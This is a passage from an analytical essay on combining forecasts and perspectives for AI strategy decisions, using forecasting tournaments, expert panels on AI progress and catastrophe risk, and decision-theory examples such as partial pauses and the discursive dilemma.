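| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise would mean little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The four outcomes were far from independent, because all of them depended on progress in language models. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities. Even with the closest possible link between them, that chance could not exceed 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. For the experts, the same limit is 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore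 a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results, though a somewhat better one for the experts'.

The experts' forecasts were closer on all four outcomes, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone choosing advisers by overall score would have had no reason to prefer the experts on AI.

### Why pooling can help overall and fail on one subject

Averaging the two groups' forecasts for the olympiad gives about 5%, which is still far too low, because averaging doesn't remove an error that both groups share.

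In an invented example, forecasters answer 38 questions, four of them about AI. On every question, their individual errors are independent and add 100 to the expected squared error. Their shared error adds 25 on most questions and 400 on the AI questions:

| Questions | One forecaster | Average of 100 forecasters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 on other subjects | 125 | 26 | 79% |
| 4 on AI | 500 | 401 | 20% |
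| All 38 | about 164 | about 65 | 60% |

Averaging the forecasts greatly reduces error across the full set of questions but barely improves the forecasts about AI. The four AI questions account for about a third of a single forecaster's total error and almost two thirds of the averaged forecast's.

Forecasters can correct a shared error if they know its direction, but in the tournament the direction depended on the subject. Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Expecting faster progress in all technologies would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

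Errors in opposite directions can also make a set of forecasts look well calibrated. Suppose a group gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events in AI and 100 in climate technology. If 40 of the AI events and none of the climate events happen, the overall rate is still 20%. A study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

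The tournament's organizers also wanted to learn whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, so they compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. The comparison used only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

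### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's medians don't show the wide range of views.

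In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, the best earlier models had solved one each, and the 14% forecast amounted to about two. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but only by about three problems, so the early arrival of the 2030 result exaggerates how many years of progress they missed.

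A survey forecast from spring 2026 was also nearly overtaken within weeks. The research organization METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time were 1.5 hours long. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

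The same survey repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions over nine months were fairly small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The two groups also moved closer together, which could mean that they were learning from the same events or that their errors were becoming more alike.

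Forecasts of the economy have changed less than forecasts of AI itself. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual forecast of 2.0%. Economists cited past growth rates and the slow adoption of earlier technologies. If AI breaks those patterns, most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them will not help. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2030 yet.

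The panel also forecasts catastrophes, and these forecasts are even harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The 2022 tournament offers little help in deciding whether to trust such numbers, because forecasters' short-run accuracy there had no clear link with their views on long-run risk.

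### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, of which six were unsolved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts:

| Deadline | Median | Middle half of experts | Top tenth gave at least |
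|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% |

AI solved one of the problems within a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* describes how a group of AI agents produced the proof and the company checked it with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent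 mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

Yet the panel's 10% for 2027 may still earn a good score. The question resolves as "no" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, whatever other mathematicians think. If people worked with AI, three of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without it. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

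The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, checked the Clay Institute's rules before forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and requires that mathematicians generally accept the solution. If the Clay Institute reports nothing sooner, the earliest possible dates are September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann. But the panel's question doesn't mention a prize, so an earlier statement by the Clay Institute that someone had found a solution might count.

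A low forecast for 2027 could therefore mean that an expert doubted AI's mathematical ability, or only that the expert knew the rules require a wait after publication. The 2030 forecast is a better test because a solution published by the end of 2028 would still have time to qualify. If the Clay Institute reports a solution by the 2030 deadline, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 on the one-outcome Brier scale, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Mayland, who gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, will score 0.36 for the 2030 forecast.

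The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were close to what someone could have calculated without considering AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. Many experts with low forecasts cited this record, and others argued that the problems needed a kind of creativity that AI lacked. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it, about two months later than Hassabis had predicted, but his inside information was still a better guide than the historical record.

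The median gave the most optimistic experts little influence, much as it did the one model in the COVID-19 hub that predicted the Delta wave. A smaller group of 17 Metaculus forecasters also expected a long wait. As late as June 2026, their median date for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although that question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

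### Forecasts from a single trend or story

Some forecasters rely mainly on one idea, such as that AI will keep improving as developers use more computing power. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story describing AI's progress year by year up to 2026. People often cite it as evidence that a good causal story can beat a crowd. In 2025, he and colleagues published another scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

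Stories like these are hard to score. If a story has 20 details that are each 80% likely, about 16 should come true, and all 20 almost never will. A grader therefore has to decide how many correct details count as success and how surprising each one was. The main events of AI 2027 are also still in the future, so the accuracy of its early details can't yet show whether its central claim is right.

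A survey about AI progress in 2025 provides a fairer comparison, because everyone answered the same questions in advance. The median forecast did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But it was too low for simple computer tasks, at 60% against a result of 72.6%, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

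These forecasts were better than those from the 2022 tournament, probably in part because they looked only one year ahead. Some respondents also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which is Kokotajlo's organization and also published AI 2027, reports how its own staff did. Among 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, where their high expectations helped because the median forecast was too low, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress and the median forecast was about right.

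Forecasts that follow a trend can also be too low if the trend speeds up. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

A serious objection to these success stories is that people remember the bold forecasts that came true. Suppose 200 people publish scenarios. Ten of them understand AI well and have a 50% chance of being broadly right, while the other 190 have a 5% chance. On average, five of the first group and nine or ten of the second will be right, so only about a third of those who were right understand AI well. If they try again with the same chances, about 84% of those who are right twice will understand AI well.

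Bold predictions look less accurate in a list that includes the failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions by AI company leaders that AI would write 90% of code, or be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. The list is short and its compilers chose the boldest claims, so it doesn't show how often careful trend forecasts succeed. But it does show that it's risky to trust Hassabis's prediction about Navier–Stokes just because he heads an AI company.

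Kokotajlo's result in the 2025 survey partly answers the objection, because it was a second test with questions fixed beforehand. Finishing in the top tenth suggests that the 2021 result wasn't just luck. However, the organization listed only staff who had agreed to share their names, and one year of related questions is a small sample. Beating 90% of individuals also doesn't show that Kokotajlo beat the median of their forecasts.

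## Does the evidence reach one-off choices about AI?

People who hold the third position doubt that the record of combined forecasts applies to AI strategy, because nobody scores strategic choices, their effects may take decades to appear, and each choice comes up only once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They grant that concrete evidence of existential risk from AI may arrive too late to act on, but think that putting numbers on the risk makes speculation look like measurement.

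However, a probability that is too unreliable to justify restricting AI is also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. A government still has to choose, since leaving AI alone is one of its options.

### Little feedback

Many of the successful combinations relied on known outcomes. Weather services use past outcomes to correct overconfident ensembles, and the COVID-19 hub used them to weight its models of deaths. Hurricane insurers have far fewer outcomes to use. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) note in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* that British regulators require insurers to hold enough money to fail at most once in 200 years, while the usable record of hurricane frequency covers at most 120 years. There is no such record for the effects of advanced AI.

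Waiting for outcomes may not settle much either, because history happens only once. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave 11% for the next 25 years and the others gave 18%, so the specialists scored better when no such attack occurred. But if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. The specialists' better record also doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' 100-year forecasts, which were almost the same (40% and 42%).

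But a lack of feedback makes it even harder to pick the best perspective. Advisers can be weighted equally without a track record, but following only one requires some reason to think that adviser is better. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters' short-run accuracy didn't indicate whose long-run estimates to trust. Argument didn't settle this either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

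This reply is a good argument against picking a favourite adviser, but it doesn't make the combined answer trustworthy. Averaging leaves shared errors in place, as it did at the turning points of the pandemic, and without outcomes nobody can measure or correct those errors.

### Long horizons

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more, far longer than the few months typical of Good Judgment Project questions, and found little useful evidence. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean machines that pass IQ tests, machines that play chess well, or something else. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and researchers usually had no baseline for judging how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of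 old long-range forecasts, but it had some of the same problems.

Muehlhauser also compared Tetlock's questions, which had precise wording and fixed answer options, with forecasts that staff at a grantmaking foundation made about their own grants. The grantmakers wrote their questions quickly, often about things they couldn't define precisely, and seldom had past frequencies to start from. Someone choosing an AI strategy is closer to the grantmakers' position. However, Muehlhauser found that accuracy in the 2005 study fell less over five years than he had assumed from hearing that it "declined toward chance".

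The best evidence on longer horizons comes from the questions about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022. Here are the average Brier scores over 5, 10 and 25 years, on the one-outcome scale:

| Question | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

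When the nuclear weapons specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising more alarms. On both subjects, the average of enough forecasts beat the typical individual at every horizon, by the most at 25 years. A more complex method that estimates how much separate information each forecaster has did better at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have useful specialized knowledge about the next decade, while their disagreements about later years are mostly noise.

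These results count against the view that combining stops working after a few years. But the researchers chose events that rarely happen and change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries on the nuclear list changed status. They describe their study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI has changed quickly, so questions about it probably don't closely resemble either kind of question in the study.

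### Choices that come up once

A method's record over many past choices can be a reason to use it for a choice made only once, just as a patient who may have only one heart operation would still prefer the surgeon whose patients survive more often. LSE's *Book Review* (2022) quotes a line to this effect from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein: "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once". A government also makes many different one-off choices and can have a policy on how to make them.

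The surgeon's record is useful because the earlier patients had similar operations. So whether a choice resembles the cases in which people tested the method matters more than whether it will recur. Kokotajlo supports imitating good forecasters' habits on AI questions by pointing out that people who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on quite different ones. That is some evidence, but IARPA selected questions for the tournament for which a sensible answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Many choices about AI depend on probabilities well below 10%, where the tournament provides little evidence.

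A good average result is reassuring if later successes can make up for a failure. But if one failure could be a permanent catastrophe, a decision-maker may reasonably accept a worse average to make that failure less likely, however closely the choice resembles the cases studied.

### The list of perspectives

A weather service knows how many models it has, but someone weighing perspectives on AI has to decide what counts as one, and the average depends on that decision. Suppose a government wants to know the chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. Economic history suggests 2%, a survey of AI researchers 10%, and trends in computing power 30%, for an average of 14%. If an adviser divides economic history into past growth, past adoption of technology and past investment booms, each suggesting 2%, the average falls to about 9%. If another adviser instead divides the computing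 trend into chips, spending and software, each suggesting 30%, the average rises to about 20%.

| List | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Three perspectives | 14% | 10% |
| Economic history divided into three | 9.2% | 2% |
| Computing trend divided into three | 20.4% | 30% |

Nobody has learned anything new, but a government that acts once the estimate reaches 12% would act if it used the first or third list and not if it used the second. The median protects against extreme estimates, but it offers even less protection here than the mean, and a vote has the same weakness.

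In the GiveWell essay's charity example, the vaccination charity wins partly because expert opinion and the track record of similar charities both favour it. If the experts base their opinion on that track record, a cluster thinker who counts both counts the same evidence twice.

The combined forecast also depends on whether people average their conclusions or the steps that lead to them. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and, if it does, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power. A second forecaster puts these chances at 90% and 20%. Both conclude that the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea is 18%, so the average of their conclusions is also 18%. Averaging each step first gives 55% for both, which multiply to about 30%.

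There are several partial remedies:

- **Group related perspectives.** Averaging within each group and then across groups brings both of the longer lists back to 14%. But if someone decides that the researchers rely on the computing trend and puts those two perspectives in one group, the result is 11%.
- **Weight by overlap.** Statisticians can give near-duplicates less weight if they know how correlated the errors are, but estimating that requires outcomes.
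- **Fix the list first.** Advisers who agree on a list before anyone sees the estimates can't choose it to get the answer they want, though the list may still be a poor one.
- **Try several lists.** If every reasonable list leads to the same decision, the choice of list doesn't matter. If not, the decision-maker should know that the average isn't what settled it.

A single explicit model has an advantage on this point. Splitting a step with a 50% chance into two steps of about 71% each doesn't change the result, as long as the estimates are consistent. But the modeller still has to choose which causes to include, and leaving one out can change the answer just as much.

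### When accuracy and value part

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing for fast AI progress means a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared means a loss of 20. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 can stand in for that chance. Going unprepared has an expected loss of 0.46 at the superforecasters' 2.3% and 1.72 at the experts' 8.6%, so preparing is worthwhile only on the experts' forecast.

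Both forecasts score badly now that AI has reached that standard, at about 0.95 and 0.84 on the one-outcome Brier scale. Yet the experts' forecast would have led to the better decision. A forecast of 30% would have scored much better, at 0.49, but would have led to the same decision to prepare as the experts' forecast. The decision in this example depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 5%, and the Brier score gives no special weight to that threshold.

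The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 2%, and it happens, their penalties are 0.998 and 0.960. That difference is small for estimates that might justify very different precautions. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which here would give penalties of 6.9 and 3.9. It penalizes forecasters much more for dismissing something that then occurs, but it can't reveal the mistake before the disaster happens.

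The hub's COVID-19 ensemble was rarely the best forecast but usually near the top. A combination like this suits a decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid large losses, provided the forecasts in it don't all miss the same danger. It is less suited to finding a rare large success.

For example, suppose a research funder can back 20 projects and is choosing between two sets. All the reviewers like the projects in the first set, and each reliably returns 2, for a total of 40. Each project in the second set has one enthusiastic reviewer and several who consider it hopeless. One in ten of these returns 50 and the rest return nothing, so 20 of them return 100 on average. If the projects are independent, there is a 12% chance that all 20 fail. A funder who can accept that risk should choose the second set, but ranking projects by average rating would select the first. The funder still needs some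 evidence that the enthusiasts are right one time in ten rather than one in a hundred.

Karnofsky was willing to act on GiveWell's early, doubtful ideas for a similar reason, which is that a good new idea can be very valuable. In the GiveWell essay, he is more wary of acting on such an idea quietly, because then nobody else can correct it. His reasoning therefore applies better to AI research than to an irreversible decision to release a dangerous system.

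### Why the spread matters

The average of 2.3% and 8.6% is 5.45%, which gives an expected loss of 1.09 from going unprepared, just enough to justify preparing. If both groups had said 5.45%, the recommendation would have been the same, but the decision-maker would have been in a different position because the groups would have agreed.

When the groups disagree, it is worth paying to find out which is right. If the superforecasters are right, the government doesn't prepare and faces an expected cost of 0.46. If the experts are right, it prepares at a cost of 1. If each group is equally likely to be right and an investigation could settle the matter in time, the expected cost is 0.73 before paying for the investigation. Preparing without investigating costs 1, so the investigation is worth up to 0.27. It would be worth nothing if both groups had said 5.45%.

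Karnofsky thinks cluster thinkers do more of this kind of investigating, because they tend to see uncertain decisions as close calls, while people who rely on one model tend to act on their best guess. He admits that it is hard to give convincing examples.

The spread can also be very lopsided. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when people multiply probabilities that could each be wrong by a large factor. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, independently of the others. The overall risk averages 12.5%, but it is below 5% in seven of the eight possible combinations and about 86% in the eighth.

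With the costs above, a government that must decide at once should still use the 12.5% and prepare. The low typical figure doesn't make the one bad combination less important. But if the government has time, it should look for evidence about which combination is real. It couldn't have learned from the average alone how useful that evidence could be.

### Choosing without an average

A decision-maker can also keep the models separate and look for a plan that does tolerably under all of them. Suppose the government could prepare partially, which costs 0.6 and reduces the loss from fast progress from 20 to 9. The table shows each plan's expected cost under the two forecasts. The last column shows how much worse the plan could be than the best plan for whichever forecast is right:

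| Plan | Cost at 2.3% | Cost at 8.6% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.46 | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| Partial preparation | 0.81 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| Full preparation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Partial preparation is never the best plan, but it is always close to the best. Averaging the two forecasts would favour full preparation, at a cost of 1.00 against 1.09 for either alternative, and so would minimizing the highest cost in each row. Keeping the models separate avoids weighting them, but the decision-maker still has to choose between these rules.

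Splitting one of the perspectives into three has no effect on this table, because identical forecasts would only repeat a column. But adding an extreme forecast can change which option wins. If a third group forecast 50%, the shortfall from partial preparation would rise to 4.1, and full preparation would win because of that group alone. Cluster thinking is meant to prevent one extreme claim from deciding the choice, and this method gives up that protection in exchange for protection against double counting.

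Roussos and colleagues offer a compromise, in which the range of models that counts depends on how much is at stake. Their example is an insurer who sells a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models put the chance between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer proceeds in four steps:

1. It starts from the model with the best record, at 0.70%, and widens the range by adding the other models in order of their records.
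2. It decides how much confidence each range deserves. Here, the first five models earn medium confidence and the first nine earn high confidence. The eighth isn't enough for high confidence because its builders designed it for another region.
3. It decides how much confidence a choice with these stakes requires. The insurer could go out of business, but nobody would die, so it settles for medium.
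4. It takes the narrowest range at that level, from 0.68% to 0.76%, and sets the price as if the worst figure in the range were true.

The table gives the lowest price per policy if the insurer sells 20 of them. Each price includes $250 for the cost of holding money in reserve.

| Basis for the price | Chance used | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $1,010 |
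| High confidence | 0.91% | $1,160 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $1,690 |

Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they already inflate the models' average because they don't trust it, but they have no principled way to decide by how much. The confidence approach requires insurers to state how cautious they want to be and apply the same standard to every decision. It also limits the influence of outlying models unless a mistake would be serious.

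This approach works less well if nobody can say which model is best. Roussos and colleagues then suggest ordering the models by their distance from an average, if a defensible average exists. In the worst case, the decision-maker has only the full range of the models' results and should have low confidence even in that range, since the truth may lie outside it. A high-stakes choice would then require a range wider than any of the models support, at the extreme from 0% to 100%.

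Long-run forecasts about AI are probably close to that worst case. With such a wide range, the worst-case rule always favors preparing if it costs only a modest amount of money. But a pause in AI development could also end terribly, for example if a less careful country took the lead. Applying the rule then means comparing two disasters, and the result depends on how bad the decision-maker thinks each would be.

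## Averaging predictions and weighing values or strategies

Advisers who disagree about how bad two disasters would be may disagree about values as well as facts, and the case for averaging predictions doesn't automatically extend to values. The proof that an average is more accurate than its typical member assumes that all the members estimate the same quantity on the same scale, and that there is a correct answer to measure their errors against. For the average to do much better than its members, those errors also have to scatter so that some cancel out. Weather models that predict tomorrow's high in degrees usually meet all these conditions.

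### One quantity, one scale and one truth

Advisers' estimates can be averaged when they are of the same quantity, such as the chance that a pause in AI development would prevent a catastrophe. But if one adviser recommends a pause, another a treaty and a third a faster national programme, there are no numbers to average.

Moral views sometimes meet this condition. Two people who both want to save as many lives as possible can average their estimates of how many lives a policy would save. If one of them instead cares about whether the policy violates anyone's rights, they are answering different questions.

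A common scale is harder to find for values than for probabilities. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, notes that in the standard theory of rational choice, a person's preferences determine their probabilities exactly, but determine their utilities (how much they want each outcome) only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

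Suppose one moral view rates a pause at 10 and no pause at 0, while another rates a pause at 0 and no pause at 8. The averages are 5 for a pause and 4 for no pause. But ratings of 0 and 16 would describe the second view's preferences equally well, and then no pause would have the higher average, 8 to 5.

Asking people to compare two harms directly only partly solves this problem. Suppose one person thinks a year of blindness is ten times as bad as a year of deafness, and another thinks the reverse. Their ratios of blindness to deafness are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. Their ratios of deafness to blindness also average 5.05, so each harm comes out about five times as bad as the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both directions.

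Averaging can reduce error only if the question has a correct answer. If there is no fact about how many lives a given loss of liberty is worth, the average of people's answers may describe the group, but it can't be closer to the truth than the individual answers are. The Condorcet jury theorem likewise assumes that one of the options is correct.

When a question has several correct answers, their average may not be correct. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed this out for neural networks that learn from examples. Averaging plans often causes the same problem.

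### Why plans do not average

People can walk around a tree on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes leads into the tree. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a robot with a similar task, pushing a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. When they trained the robot to predict the average action, it pushed the block forward into the obstacle.

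In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. A model that averaged the two never succeeded, while one that learned only one of them succeeded 85% of the time. But on standard robot benchmarks, where the demonstrators mostly did the same thing in the same situation, a model that predicted the average action remained competitive.

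Whether two plans can be blended therefore depends on how well the options between them work. Money is often easy to divide. In the earlier example of preparing for fast AI progress, partial preparation cost 60% as much as full preparation and removed 55% of the loss. Blending works badly when each part of a plan is useful only with the rest in place.

In AI policy, one coherent plan is for every leading developer to pause. Another is for cautious developers to stay at the frontier and do safety research there. Combining parts of the two plans could lead to a pause that only the cautious developers join. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that such a pause "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

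Suppose cautious developers do half of all frontier research and spend 30% of their effort on safety, while the others spend 5%. Out of every 100 units of research, 17.5 go to safety and 82.5 to other work. If the cautious developers pause and can no longer do useful safety research, safety work falls by 86%, to 2.5 units, and other work falls by 42%, to 47.5. The drop in other work gives some extra time, but with these numbers the partial pause could easily be worse than either full plan.

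Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company has a commercial interest in this change, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

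Karnofsky raises a similar concern in *We're Not Ready*, that regulation with many loopholes might lead the people most concerned about risk to leave AI development while less concerned people race ahead. He finds it hard to say whether such partial pauses would be good. A partial pause could still help if it slowed the leading developers, or if others later joined. Anyone who proposes one has to show that it works on its own, because the merits of the two full plans don't carry over to it.

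Cluster thinking avoids some of this trouble when people use it to choose among given actions, because they weigh the perspectives without blending the actions. But a committee that votes separately on each part of a plan can choose a combination that none of its members would support.

### The discursive dilemma

Votes on reasons can also contradict a vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

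| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's positions are inconsistent with each other, even though each judge's own views are consistent. If the court votes only on liability, the defendant is found not liable. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant is found liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

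The dilemma can arise even if everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each favours the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises would commit the workers to a plan they all reject. Three advisers could disagree in the same way about a pause in AI development if they thought it justified only when the danger was serious, the rules were enforceable and the drawbacks were bearable.

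Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It treats all the people alike.
- It treats all the propositions alike.
- It always gives the group a complete, consistent set of judgments that includes everything those judgments imply.

A group can avoid this problem by giving something up. It can let one person decide, or it can vote on the premises and accept what follows from them, which means treating the conclusion differently from the premises. But there may be several ways to divide a question into premises, and logic doesn't determine which one the group should use.

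Discussion may also help if it shifts people's views so that the group could stand in a single row where, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. If the group has an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's majority judgments match that person's, which are consistent.

Averaging probabilities removes the contradiction, but the court still has to choose. If a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, the judges' averages are 67% for a valid contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for both. These numbers are consistent because the two premises need not be independent. But a court that accepts anything above 50% would again accept each premise and reject the two together. Multiplying the averages for the two premises gives 44% instead of 33%, a discrepancy like the one in Tetlock's example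 of North Korea.

### When agreement is spurious

Unanimous support for an action can also rest on contradictory beliefs. Suppose a government is considering an action that costs each of two people 1. If the government acts, A also gains 10 if a later event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for B. A thinks the event is 80% likely, and B thinks it is 20% likely.

| | Chance of the event | Result if it happens | Result if it doesn't | Expected result | After the cost |
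|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | −10 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 20% | −10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Averaged beliefs and stakes | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

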